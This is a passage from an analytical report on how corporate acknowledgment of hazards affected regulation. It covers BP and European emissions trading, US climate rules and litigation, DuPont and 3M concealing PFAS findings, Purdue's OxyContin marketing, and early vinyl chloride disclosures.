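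David Victor and Joshua House interviewed the managers and traders for a 2006 article in *Energy Policy* and found that the scheme was less of a market than it looked. No money changed hands when units traded permits, and senior executives were ready to loosen the limit if permits became too expensive. The scheme mainly made managers notice cheap ways to save energy. It was a good way to run an efficiency drive, but it could not show whether trading would force expensive cuts on companies that resisted them.

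Governments took it as encouragement anyway. Britain opened a voluntary trading scheme in 2002 and offered £215 million to companies that joined, including BP. The European Commission proposed a compulsory scheme in 2001, member states agreed on it in 2003, and it began in January 2005. Jonas Meckling, a political scientist who wrote a history of carbon trading, argues that energy companies, notably BP, and business-friendly environmental groups made trading respectable and won political support for it.

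BP probably did not make Europe's limits come sooner. The European Union had wanted binding targets before Browne spoke, and at Kyoto it accepted a cut of 8%. It had not settled how to meet that target. A proposed European carbon tax had failed in the 1990s because taxes need the consent of every member state and industry had lobbied hard against it. Emissions trading counted as environmental policy and could pass by a majority. If companies like BP made trading acceptable, they may have saved Europe a few more years of argument over a tax. But the idea did not depend on BP, since American officials had pushed for trading at Kyoto and the US had used it for sulfur dioxide since 1995.

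The scheme was also lenient at first. Governments issued too many permits and gave nearly all of them away, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. One would expect such leniency if companies had shaped the agenda. Later reforms made the scheme much stricter. By 2024, emissions from the power plants and factories it covers had fallen to about half their 2005 level, though subsidies for renewable energy caused part of the fall.

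In the United States the speech had no visible effect on the law. The Senate passed its resolution two months later. Shell, Ford and other companies left the coalition over the next three years, and it disbanded in 2002, but by then Bush had rejected the treaty. BP tried again in 2007 by joining an alliance of companies and environmental groups that asked Congress for a national cap-and-trade system for emissions. The House passed such a bill by 219 to 212 in 2009. BP left the alliance in February 2010, and the bill died in the Senate that summer.

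BP's conduct became less consistent after Browne left in 2007. In a later lecture, CCCEP's *A fractured future*, he recalled that the financial crisis and the shale gas boom soon pushed climate change aside. BP closed its solar business in 2011. In 2018 it gave about $13 million to the campaign that defeated a carbon fee in Washington State, saying it supported carbon pricing but objected to the fee's design. In 2020 it promised to cut oil and gas output by 40% within a decade. It reduced that target to 25% in 2023, then abandoned it in 2025 and raised its spending on oil and gas.

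BP's break therefore moved European rules toward emissions trading and perhaps sped them up a little, but it did neither in the United States. It is a weaker test of acknowledgment than it first appears, because BP acknowledged the risk and proposed its preferred remedy in the same speech. The effect in Europe seems to have come from the remedy, since European governments already believed the IPCC, the United Nations' scientific panel on climate change, about the risk.

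### US rules and lawsuits in late 2026

The EPA found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and set its first limits for cars the next year. In February 2026 it withdrew the finding and repealed the limits for all cars, trucks and engines, saying that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set them (EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*). It later repealed part of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants. States and campaign groups have challenged both decisions, and the vehicle case was still pending on 19 November (Jones 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Federal limits on carbon from cars began 33 years after Black's briefing at Exxon and, if the repeal survives, will have lasted 16 years.

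State and local governments have sued oil companies over what they told the public. *Big Oil Accountability Lawsuits*, a list kept by the Center for Climate Integrity, a campaign group, covers 20 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, and also includes cases about plastics. The plaintiffs mostly allege deception, failure to warn or nuisance, and seek money rather than emission limits. Documents continue to emerge from the suits. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) describes previously undisclosed records of the company's internal deliberations that the Massachusetts attorney general filed in court.

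Most of these cases now depend on the Supreme Court. On 5 October 2026 it heard an appeal by ExxonMobil and the Canadian company Suncor, which the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, had sued over climate damage. The companies argue that federal law preempts the suit because the Constitution and the Clean Air Act leave interstate pollution to the federal government. Boulder answers that it is suing over deception, which the act does not regulate. Drugmand (2026), in *Climate Deception Suit Comes To The Supreme Court*, points out that the Trump administration supports the companies while the EPA says that the same act gives it no power over greenhouse gases. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether that meant "nobody can sue at all".

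Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) judged that most justices doubted Boulder's case, while ABC News's *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* considered them split. Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit with those over tobacco and opioids and asked why those had been allowed to proceed. The companies' lawyer replied that the tobacco and opioid suits concerned more specific harms and did not involve air or water pollution. The court could also decide that it took the appeal too early, since there has been no trial. It will probably rule by June 2027.

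A ruling for Boulder would let the case go to trial, with Exxon's research as central evidence. As in Polinsky and Shavell's model, this kind of liability could discourage research. The lawsuits rely on Exxon's climate research because it was some of the best in the industry. A ruling for the companies would remove most of the legal risk of having known about climate change and denied it, at a time when the EPA has given up its own limits on carbon from vehicles.

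## PFAS: concealment, a voluntary phase-out and late limits

Exxon's scientists published much of their climate research, but DuPont and 3M, the main American makers of PFAS, kept important findings from regulators and the public. In 2000, before any federal rule required it, 3M announced that it would stop making some of the chemicals, and their levels in Americans' blood then fell quickly. The first national limits on PFAS in drinking water did not come until 2024, and in late 2026 the EPA was trying to withdraw several of them.

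PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are thousands of synthetic chemicals that contain carbon-fluorine bonds. The European Commission's *PFAS pollution* explains that these bonds are among the strongest in organic chemistry, so the chemicals do not break down easily. Manufacturers have used them since the 1940s in nonstick pans, stain-resistant fabric, food packaging and firefighting foam. The two best studied are PFOS, which came from products including 3M's Scotchgard fabric protector, and PFOA, which DuPont bought from 3M to make Teflon.

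Delay does more harm with PFAS than with most pollutants because PFAS persist. A person's body takes about five years to clear half of its PFOS. Someone who absorbs the same small amount every day will eventually carry about seven years' worth. A rule that stops production does not remove the PFAS already in rivers and wells.

### What DuPont and 3M knew

Gaber, Bero and Woodruff read 39 company documents from 1961 to 2006 for *The Devil they Knew* (2023). The lawyer Robert Bilott obtained them by suing DuPont over pollution from its Teflon plant in West Virginia. He gave them to documentary makers, who donated them to an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, according to UCSF's *Makers of PFAS Chemicals Covered up the Dangers* (2023).

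Gaber and colleagues compared the documents with published research. Their search of a medical database for papers on PFAS toxicity up to 2002 returned 595 results, only 66 of them from before 1980. They also checked each document for six ways of influencing science that earlier researchers had identified in tobacco and other industries, such as steering research questions or suppressing unfavorable results. They found four of the six, most often suppression, and conclude that the industry's influence was marked "more by the production of silence than by the manufacture of doubt".

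In 1961 Dorothy Hood, DuPont's chief of toxicology, reported that chemicals used to make Teflon enlarged the livers of rats at low doses. She advised handling the chemicals "with extreme care". A 1970 memo described PFOA as highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. In 1978 a DuPont doctor found borderline or raised liver readings in about 60% of 31 exposed workers. The company later had the samples tested again and chose the laboratory with the more permissive definition of normal.

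The most alarming evidence came in 1980 and 1981. DuPont asked about eight recent pregnancies among women who had worked with PFOA. Two of the babies had eye defects, and a third had PFOA in its umbilical cord blood. A 3M study had also reported eye defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont moved women away from the chemical but told its staff that it knew of no evidence that PFOA had caused birth defects at the company. Eight pregnancies are too few to show that PFOA caused the defects, but the findings justified telling the workers and studying more births.

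In 1975 two university scientists found a fluorine compound in ordinary blood-bank samples and asked 3M whether its products could be the source. The company claimed not to know, but its chemists soon identified the compound as PFOS. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* notes that 3M researchers also documented PFOS and PFOA in fish in the 1970s.

The archive is small and comes mostly from litigation against one company. Gaber and colleagues found no documents showing that the industry paid for favorable research, but this may reflect what Bilott's lawsuits covered. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other internal documents that describe a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS. 3M told TIME that Gaber and colleagues relied largely on documents already published, and that it had already responded to many mischaracterizations of them.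 Some of the evidence was public by 1980, when 3M's medical director published a paper reporting raised levels of fluorochemicals in workers' blood, although he concluded that they had caused no ill effects.

### Twenty-one years or forty

Gaber and colleagues give two figures for how far public knowledge lagged behind the companies'. In the abstract, they put the lag at forty years, counting from the 1970 memo. Forty years would end in about 2011, when a panel of scientists set up under a legal settlement with DuPont began to link PFOA to human disease. In the results section, they write that the industry had several studies showing harm "at least 21 years" before the public did. They give no dates for this, but 1981 to 2002 would fit, since they treat 2002 as the start of the surge in public research.

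The two figures seem to measure different things. Forty years is roughly the time until scientists established that PFOA was linked to disease in people, and 21 years is the minimum time until the first public warnings. The 40-year figure is weaker because the 1970 memo seems to describe short-term poisoning, and DuPont could not have learned from it that drinking contaminated water for years was linked to kidney cancer. Independent scientists were also reporting liver damage in animals during the 1980s, about two decades after Hood's report. The companies' lead was closer to 20 years than 40 on the evidence that mattered most to the public, that these chemicals built up in people and could reach a fetus.

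### The duty to report

DuPont had no general duty to tell the government about Hood's rats in 1961. Congress created one in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which requires a company to inform the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk, unless it knows that the agency already has the information. The duty was in force when DuPont learned of the cord blood result in 1981, but the company did not report it. It also did not promptly report that PFOA had reached public water supplies near the plant. In 1991 it decided that it had nothing to report to the EPA because, in its view, no health hazard existed.

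The EPA learned of these omissions from outsiders. In 2001, Bilott sent the agency documents from his first lawsuit. The Environmental Working Group, a campaign organization, then filed a petition. The group claimed in CSRwire's *EPA Fines Teflon Maker DuPont for Chemical Cover-Up* (2005) that this petition prompted the case the agency opened in July 2004. In December 2005, DuPont settled eight alleged violations by paying a $10.25 million penalty and promising to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects.

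EPA (2005) called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained, but the whole settlement came to less than 2% of DuPont's $1 billion in annual revenue from products made with PFOA. The company admitted no liability and, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose discourages companies from testing their products. DuPont and 3M kept testing after their duty to report to the EPA took effect and withheld some of the results, which suggests that they did not expect the agency to find out. A reporting duty can speed up regulation only if companies fear the penalty for ignoring it. The EPA acted 23 years after the first omission it charged.

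### 3M leaves the market

In 1997 a 3M chemist, Kris Hansen, again found PFOS in blood-bank samples. The company notified the EPA in May 1998 and gave it more data over the next two years. On 16 May 2000 the company announced that it would stop making PFOS, PFOA and related chemicals, and it had largely done so by the end of 2002.

3M acknowledged the hazard only in part. It said that the chemicals persisted in the environment and were widespread in people, but that the levels found posed no risk. The acknowledgment was also less voluntary than it looked, since EPA officials told the *New York Times* that week that they had pressed the company to act. The affected products made up only about 2% of 3M's sales, and the company later reformulated Scotchgard with PFBS, a PFAS with a shorter carbon chain.

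The EPA followed in 2002 with rules covering 88 chemicals related to PFOS. Anyone who wanted to make or import them for a new use had to notify the agency at least 90 days in advance, so that it could review and restrict the plan. The rules did not cover a few existing uses, including aircraft hydraulic fluid and semiconductor manufacturing. They were the first binding federal rules aimed at PFAS, and came two years after 3M's announcement and 27 years after 3M identified PFOS in blood. They met little resistance because the main American producer had already left the market. Their main effect was to keep other companies from taking its place in the United States.

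3M's announcement also helped to expose DuPont. As Nathaniel Rich reported in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2016, Bilott was struggling to learn what PFOA was until a chemistry expert recalled an article about a similar compound that 3M was abandoning. Bilott then won a court order for DuPont's files. A DuPont lawyer wrote in 2000 that the West Virginia plant had recognized that "it must get public first". One company's admission therefore led outsiders to evidence that another was hiding, which is probably the clearest way acknowledgment hastened regulation of PFAS.

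It did not make DuPont stop using PFOA. After losing its supplier, DuPont began making the chemical itself in North Carolina in 2002.

### The stewardship program

In January 2006, six weeks after DuPont's settlement, the EPA asked eight companies to cut PFOA and related long-chain chemicals voluntarily. They were Arkema, Asahi, Ciba (later part of BASF), Clariant, Daikin, DuPont, Solvay Solexis and 3M's subsidiary Dyneon. EPA's *Fact Sheet* attributes the request to the chemicals' persistence, their presence in Americans' blood and their harmful effects on laboratory animals. The companies promised to cut factory emissions of the chemicals and the amount in their products by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010, and to work toward eliminating them by 2015. They faced no penalty for missing either target, but they had to publish annual progress reports.

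Four of the eight companies, including DuPont and 3M's subsidiary, met the 2010 target, according to ISHN's *EPA says industry is voluntarily reducing toxic chemicals*. By the end of the program, all eight reported that they had met the 2015 goals. EPA (2017) left confidential business information out of the final results, so the public cannot check every figure. For Arkema, it reported only that the company "met the program goals".

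The program covered only those eight companies. Others could still import products containing the chemicals, and the EPA did not close most of that gap with a binding rule until 2020.

### Limits in the United States and Europe

For years the EPA offered only advice on PFAS in drinking water. In 2016 it advised that PFOA and PFOS together should not exceed 70 parts per trillion, but utilities did not have to follow this. New Jersey set the first state limit on a PFAS in drinking water in 2018. In April 2024 the EPA issued national limits of 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS and 10 each for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX. It also set a separate limit for mixtures, which covered PFBS as well as those last three. Water systems had until 2027 to test and until 2029 to comply.

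Utilities and industry groups sued, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind all the limits except those for PFOA and PFOS, which utilities would have until 2031 to meet. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records that the EPA asked a federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the other limits, and that the court refused in January 2026 to do so without a full hearing. The agency then proposed the rescission and the extension as new rules in May, and the court heard the main case in September. According to Jones's *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026), neither proposal was final by 21 November, so the 2024 limits were still law.

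The EPA has withdrawn its guidance on preventing PFAS pollution (SEJ 2026, *EPA Withdraws Guidance Preventing PFAS From Entering Drinking Water*). But in August a court upheld the designation of PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which can make polluters pay for cleanup (Quinn 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation*).

The European Union restricted PFOS in a 2006 directive that took effect in 2008. It has since restricted other PFAS, and most recently added a family of long-chain acids to its list of persistent organic pollutants, according to Générations Futures' *PFAS : les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21)* (2026). In 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting PFAS as a group. The proposal covers around 14,000 chemicals, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted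 derogations*.

The European Chemicals Agency's two scientific committees both support a broad restriction. According to Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase*, the risk committee favors a full ban, while the socio-economic committee prefers a ban with exemptions for particular uses. The socio-economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) forecasts legislation in early 2027. The process has taken more than five years. The day before that opinion, the European Court of Auditors criticized slow regulation and patchy enforcement. Its report, *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026), found that a third of member states carry out no checks to enforce existing restrictions under chemicals law.

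### Did the phase-out replace a rule?

Blood tests are the best evidence that the voluntary cuts worked. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has measured PFAS in a national sample of Americans since 1999. The table gives typical levels (geometric means) in micrograms per liter of blood serum.

| Survey | PFOS | PFOA | PFNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | 30.4 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| 2003–2004 | 20.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
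| 2007–2008 | 13.2 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 2011–2012 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 2017–2018 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Blood levels of PFOS fell by 79% between 2003–2004 and 2017–2018. If all exposure had ended, the fall would have been about 86%, assuming the body clears half its PFOS every five years. 3M's exit therefore achieved nearly as much as any rule could have over that period. Chinese manufacturers increased production after 3M left, but they made only a few hundred tonnes a year in the mid-2000s, compared with about 3,500 tonnes at 3M in 2000.

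PFOA dropped after 3M left, then stayed level while DuPont and others kept using it. It fell again after 2008, as the companies in the stewardship program made their cuts. Lawsuits and the 2005 penalty may have contributed, but the table does not distinguish their effects from the program's. PFNA, which 3M's exit did little to reduce, doubled before it began to fall.

A rule would almost certainly have been slower than the voluntary cuts the EPA accepted in 2000 and 2006, and the agency had little prospect of requiring them. It had spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, but a court struck down most of it in 1991 because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome option. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the Toxic Substances Control Act for decades, and Congress did not rewrite the provision until 2016.

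But the cuts did make it easier to put off regulation. In 2009 the EPA said it would consider restricting long-chain PFAS under the same provision it had used for asbestos. It never proposed a restriction, relying instead on the stewardship program and rules on new uses. EPA (2006) said the agency was working to add PFOA to the national register of toxic releases, which would have forced factories to report their emissions. PFAS were added to the register only after Congress ordered it in December 2019. Egorov and Harstad's model predicts this kind of waiting.

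The delay mattered most for the replacements. By 2010 companies had developed more than 150 alternatives to long-chain PFAS, many of them PFAS themselves. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX under a 2009 agreement with the EPA that required the company to capture most emissions. Researchers later found GenX at an average of 631 parts per trillion in river water entering a treatment plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, downstream of DuPont's factory. Chemours, which took over the factory from DuPont, said another process there had released GenX as a by-product since 1980, so the phase-out did not cause all of this pollution.

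National blood surveys reveal little about exposure to GenX or PFBS, because both leave the body within days or weeks. People can drink them daily without building up the levels that made PFOS easy to detect. The decline in the table therefore shows that exposure to the older chemicals fell, but not necessarily exposure to PFAS as a whole.

For PFOS, the phase-out was probably better than any rule the EPA could have written in 2000, but it was a poor substitute for a rule on the whole group in dealing with the replacements. The EPA might not have managed to issue such a rule, though. GenX and PFBS are among the chemicals that would lose their federal drinking water limits under the May 2026 proposal.

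## Opioids: a hazard blamed on misuse in an already regulated market

The makers of PFAS sold them for decades before any agency reviewed them. Purdue Pharma, by contrast, could not sell its painkiller OxyContin until the FDA had approved the drug and its label. Federal law also placed it in the most tightly controlled class of legal medicines. Purdue conceded in 2000 and 2001 that people were abusing the drug, and accepted a stronger warning within months. But the FDA did not require opioid makers to train prescribers until 2012, and Purdue stopped marketing to doctors mainly because of lawsuits.

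### A selling point on the label

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid about twice as potent as morphine. Each tablet releases the drug over 12 hours, so it holds more oxycodone than an ordinary painkiller does. In December 1995 the FDA allowed Purdue to state on the label that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The theory was that abusers want a quick high, which a slow-release tablet would not give them.

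Purdue admitted in the *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), part of its first plea deal in the US District Court for the Western District of Virginia, that it had no clinical study showing OxyContin to be less addictive or less prone to abuse than other painkillers. An FDA reviewer had judged the drug equivalent to ordinary oxycodone and wrote that he "would not allow a 'better' claim".

The label claim was commercially important. Purdue held focus groups with forty doctors in 1995, and some named the potential for abuse as the drug's biggest drawback. *Origins of an Epidemic* (Meier, 2018) cites an internal report from that year that called the claim a possible "principal selling tool". Sales representatives then went well beyond the claim, telling some doctors that OxyContin gave no "buzz" and could help them "weed out" addicts.

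Doctors wrote about 317,000 OxyContin prescriptions in 1996 and 7.2 million in 2002, according to *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. About 85% of that year's prescriptions in 2002 were for pain other than cancer.

### What Purdue knew by 1999

Purdue's executives testified that they learned of growing abuse only in early 2000, when the US attorney in Maine warned doctors about it. The company's records suggest that it had earlier signs.

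| Date | What Purdue had | What Purdue said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2001 | A company test that recovered about 68% of the oxycodone from a crushed tablet | Representatives told some doctors that the drug was hard to extract for injection |
| 1998 | A Canadian study in which slow-release morphine fetched the highest street price of any prescription opioid | Gave a sales official an older survey to show doctors, which had found that abusers did not want slow-release drugs |
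| 1999 | Reports of people snorting OxyContin, altering prescriptions and robbing a pharmacy | Its head of research testified in 2001 that for four years "we did not hear of any particular problem" |
| February 2001 | A review that found possible withdrawal symptoms in 11 patients in an arthritis study | Kept distributing an article suggesting that patients on low doses could stop abruptly |

Purdue admitted to the extraction test and the withdrawal review when it pleaded guilty. The 1998 and 1999 entries come from a confidential memo that federal prosecutors wrote in 2006 and Meier obtained. The memo gives only the prosecutors' side, and no jury tested its claims. Senior Justice Department officials declined to support the felony charges that the prosecutors recommended against three executives. A defense lawyer said that nobody brought concealment charges "because none of that happened".

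In one of the memo's best-known findings, prosecutors identified 117 sales notes from 1997 to 1999 containing "street value", "crush" or "snort". But GAO's figures on staffing and expected visits imply that Purdue's representatives visited doctors well over a million times in those years. The notes show that word of abuse had reached the company, but not that it was common.

Purdue's experience with MS Contin, its older slow-release morphine, is more damaging evidence. In 1996 a company scientist reported that people were discussing MS Contin online as a source of morphine. In June 2000 Purdue's head of marketing recalled hearing of MS Contin abuse "all the time and from everywhere" when he managed sales in the Midwest. The company therefore had reason to doubt the theory on OxyContin's label almost from the start. It did not send the Canadian study to the FDA. It later said that it had no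 duty to send the study and that the study was small.

If Purdue had solid evidence by 1999, its silence delayed a stronger warning by about two years. That is short compared with the delays over lead or PFAS, but prescriptions doubled between 1999 and 2001.

### How far the FDA shared the error

Purdue's best defense is that the FDA approved the label. Agency officials told GAO that the original wording was "unfortunate" but reflected what was known at the time. They had not foreseen that people would crush the tablets on a large scale to snort or inject them. The 1995 label also listed OxyContin's abuse liability as similar to morphine's, so doctors had some warning. When the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) complained that Purdue had minimized the risk, GAO replied that the company had relied on the approved label. Many medical bodies believed at the time that doctors were undertreating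 pain.

The FDA also supervised Purdue's marketing poorly. In 1998, Purdue distributed 15,000 copies of a promotional video without the required submission to the FDA for review. It submitted a second version in February 2001, but the FDA did not review it until GAO asked about it in October 2002. The agency had 39 staff positions to oversee the promotion of every drug on the market, and received about 34,000 pieces of promotional material in 2001. Curtis Wright, who had overseen the FDA's review of OxyContin, later took a job at Purdue.

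This defense applies to the sentence on the label but not to the sales pitch based on it. The FDA did not approve the claims about "buzz" and extraction, and it had not seen much of what Purdue knew about MS Contin.

### Conceding abuse but defending prescribing

In November 2000 Purdue qualified its label's claim that delayed absorption reduced abuse liability by adding "when used properly for the management of pain". The company thereby admitted that people were abusing the drug, and implied that those who used it improperly were at fault. The makers of leaded gasoline had similarly blamed poisoned workers in 1924. Reports from patients did not fit Purdue's account. In May 2000 its medical staff had told managers that callers were asking "quite a bit" about being unable to stop the drug without withdrawal symptoms.

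In July 2001 the FDA approved a new label with a boxed warning, the strongest kind, about abuse and the danger of crushing the tablets. The new label removed the claim about reduced abuse. It also replaced a statement that addiction was rare when doctors used opioids legitimately with an admission that nobody had the data to say how common it was.

Purdue submitted a risk management plan the next month, promising to train its sales force on the new label, educate doctors and the public, and build a surveillance system called RADARS to track abuse. The company had already withdrawn its strongest tablet and given doctors tamper-resistant prescription pads. It also said it was developing a pill that would be harder to abuse.

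Most of these measures targeted forgers, dealers and teenagers. Since the launch, Purdue had received detailed data on how much each doctor prescribed and used it to direct its sales visits, but it did not use the data to look for suspicious prescribing until the fall of 2002. By September 2003 it had referred 39 doctors and other health professionals to the authorities.

### Whether the plan put off tighter limits

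The FDA's own definition of a risk management program included limits on supply and restrictions on who could prescribe a drug. Purdue's plan for OxyContin contained neither, although the agency had imposed strict controls of this kind on thalidomide in 1998. Until Congress changed the law in 2007, the FDA could withdraw a drug but could not order new warnings on one already on sale, so it had to negotiate any new OxyContin warnings with Purdue.

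In 2003 the DEA suggested restricting promotional gifts for drugs in OxyContin's class to items related to medical practice, after Purdue had given out fishing hats and plush toys. The DEA also wanted stringent risk plans in place before such drugs went on sale. GAO recommended only that the FDA encourage companies to include monitoring in their plans, which remained optional.

The FDA did not approve a compulsory risk program for long-acting opioids until July 2012, eleven years after Purdue's voluntary plan. The program required manufacturers to pay for training but did not require doctors to take it. In March 2016, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a nonbinding guideline that advised doctors to try other treatments first for chronic pain and to keep opioid doses low. That month, Massachusetts became the first state to limit a patient's first opioid prescription to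 seven days.

Purdue's account of the problem appears to have contributed to the delay. The government's most visible response was policing, and the DEA made 302 arrests in OxyContin cases in fiscal years 2001 and 2002. The data were too poor for GAO to determine whether heavier sales led to more abuse. Until 2006, Purdue owned the system meant to supply better data, so the company promoting the drug controlled much of the evidence about its abuse, as Ethyl had with lead.

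But Purdue was not the only cause. In October 2001 the DEA joined 21 pain and health organizations in a statement calling for a balance between preventing abuse and treating pain. Regulators who feared leaving patients in pain would have hesitated to impose strict limits whatever Purdue offered. OxyContin prescriptions rose by less than 1% in 2002, compared with 21% the year before, so the 2001 measures may also have done some good, though publicity about overdoses could explain the slowdown too.

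The plan probably helped delay restrictions for the first few years, when it could still seem adequate. It is a weaker explanation for the delay after 2003. In a survey that year, 67% of state and local police agencies told the National Drug Intelligence Center that OxyContin was commonly diverted and abused. Yet the Justice Department's inspector general later found that the DEA had raised the national production quota for oxycodone by about 400% between 2002 and 2013.

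### The pill that was harder to crush

Purdue replaced OxyContin in August 2010 with a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. Theodore Cicero and colleagues surveyed about 2,600 people entering treatment for opioid dependence. They reported in 2012 that the share naming OxyContin as their main drug had fallen from 36% to 13% within 21 months, while heroin use had nearly doubled.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, tested whether the 2010 reformulation of OxyContin had caused the rise in heroin use. The pill changed in every state at once, so they compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common before 2010 with states where it had been rarer. Heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been highest, as would be expected if the new pill pushed people to heroin. The researchers estimated that the change explained as much as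 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010.

The comparison could mislead if something else had affected the same states at the same time. Fentanyl, a much stronger opioid that dealers mix with heroin, spread first in the eastern United States. But Alpert and colleagues found that the gap opened immediately after the reformulation, before fentanyl was widespread. They found less evidence that the new pill reduced opioid deaths overall. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power similarly estimated, from changes in national death rates, that a heroin death replaced each prescription opioid death the new pill prevented.

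Alpert cautioned in an American Economic Association article that the new pill might still prevent people from starting to abuse opioids, and that those benefits would appear only later. Powell and Pacula followed the states for longer and reported in 2021 that overdose deaths had kept growing faster in states with greater exposure to the reformulation.

The reformulation followed from Purdue's account of the problem as misuse. A pill that resists crushing does not help a patient who becomes dependent by swallowing it as prescribed, and the new version came after millions of people had already misused the old one. The reformulation also protected Purdue's sales. In April 2013, as the patent on the original version expired, the FDA announced that it would not approve generic copies of that version because of the risk of abuse.

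### What the courts did

The FDA sent Purdue letters objecting to its advertising in May 2000 and January 2003, but neither carried a fine. Prosecutors in western Virginia issued nearly 600 subpoenas and reviewed several million records, US attorney John Brownlee told the Senate in *Statement of John L. Brownlee* (2007). In May 2007 an affiliate, the Purdue Frederick Company, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead and agreed to pay $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors that required no proof they knew of the wrongdoing. They agreed to pay another $34.5 million, and none went to prison. Purdue Pharma kept selling the drug under five years of outside review.

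Judge James Jones noted in *United States of America v. The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc., et al* (2007) that courts had consistently found that private plaintiffs could not show that Purdue's misbranding had caused their injuries. A patient might have forged a prescription, or a doctor might have prescribed OxyContin even without the misbranding. Blaming misuse therefore also worked as a legal defense.

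Purdue's misconduct continued after its first guilty plea in May 2007. JURIST's *Purdue Pharma pleads guilty to conspiracy charges for aggressive marketing of opioids* (2020) reports that the company pleaded guilty in November 2020 to three felonies, including a conspiracy to obstruct the DEA that ran from May 2007 to March 2017. Purdue had told the DEA that it had an effective program against diversion while marketing to more than 100 health care providers it had good reason to suspect of diverting drugs. It had offered monitoring as a safeguard in 2001, but its later claims about that monitoring were part of a fraud on the regulator.

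Compliance Today (2021) reports penalties of a $3.5 billion fine and $2 billion in forfeiture, but Purdue had been bankrupt since 2019 and could not pay most of this. It had stopped promoting opioids to doctors in February 2018, as a growing number of states and cities sued it. An injunction in the bankruptcy case later made that commitment enforceable.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a settlement that would have shielded the Sacklers, Purdue's owners, from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to it. A judge approved a new plan in November 2025. It provides about $7.4 billion over 15 years, mostly from the family, and protects them only from lawsuits by those who consent. Like the tobacco settlement, it requires the release of millions of internal documents. The Sacklers lost the company, which now operates as Knoa Pharma, but OxyContin is still on the market.

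## Comparison cases: vinyl chloride, ozone-depleting chemicals, gene splicing and nuclear power

The cases so far are well known partly because companies hid or played down a hazard and someone later exposed them. They provide little evidence about what happens when people speak up before anyone is hurt, or when a law follows quickly. The histories of vinyl chloride, ozone-depleting chemicals, gene splicing and nuclear power include examples of both.

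| Case | Who spoke, and when | Harm by then | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride | B.F. Goodrich, January 1974 | Workers had died of a rare cancer | Emergency limit in 10 weeks, permanent limit within the year |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | DuPont, which accepted limits in 1986 | Ozone loss over Antarctica | Treaty signed in 1987, in force from 1989 |
| Gene splicing | Researchers, July 1974 | None | Conditions on federal grants in 1976, no federal statute |
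| Nuclear power | Power companies, reactor makers and insurers, mid-1950s | None from commercial reactors | Liability law in 1957, added to licensing from 1954 |

### Vinyl chloride

Factories make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas. In 1954 the chemical industry's American trade association set a workplace ceiling of 500 parts per million (ppm). Dow Chemical found liver damage in animals at much lower levels, published its results in 1961 and recommended a limit of 50 ppm. Other manufacturers did not adopt that limit. According to Soffritti, Sass and colleagues in *Vinyl chloride*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's second volume, the volunteer body that recommended workplace limits proposed Dow's figure in 1965 but postponed the change after companies objected. The United States had no agency with general power over workplace air until the Occupational Safety and Health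 Administration (OSHA) opened in 1971, and OSHA first adopted the 500 ppm ceiling.

Companies kept later findings to themselves. In 1964 John Creech, a physician at Goodrich's PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, found workers with a rare disease that destroys the finger bones. Goodrich brought in Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's medical expert, and later asked other manufacturers to "use discretion in making the problem public". In 1972 European companies told American ones that the Italian researcher Cesare Maltoni had found cancers in rats breathing vinyl chloride at 250 ppm, half the legal limit. The American companies had signed an agreement to keep his findings confidential.

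In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the government's research agency for workplace hazards, asked for information on vinyl chloride. The trade association met NIOSH officials that July. Accounts of what it told them differ, though both could be true. Jones (1977), in the NIOSH report *Worker Exposure to Vinyl Chloride in Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride Production*, says the association described a European study showing tumors in animals. Soffritti and colleagues say it mentioned only an older experiment at 30,000 ppm, which would have worried officials much less.

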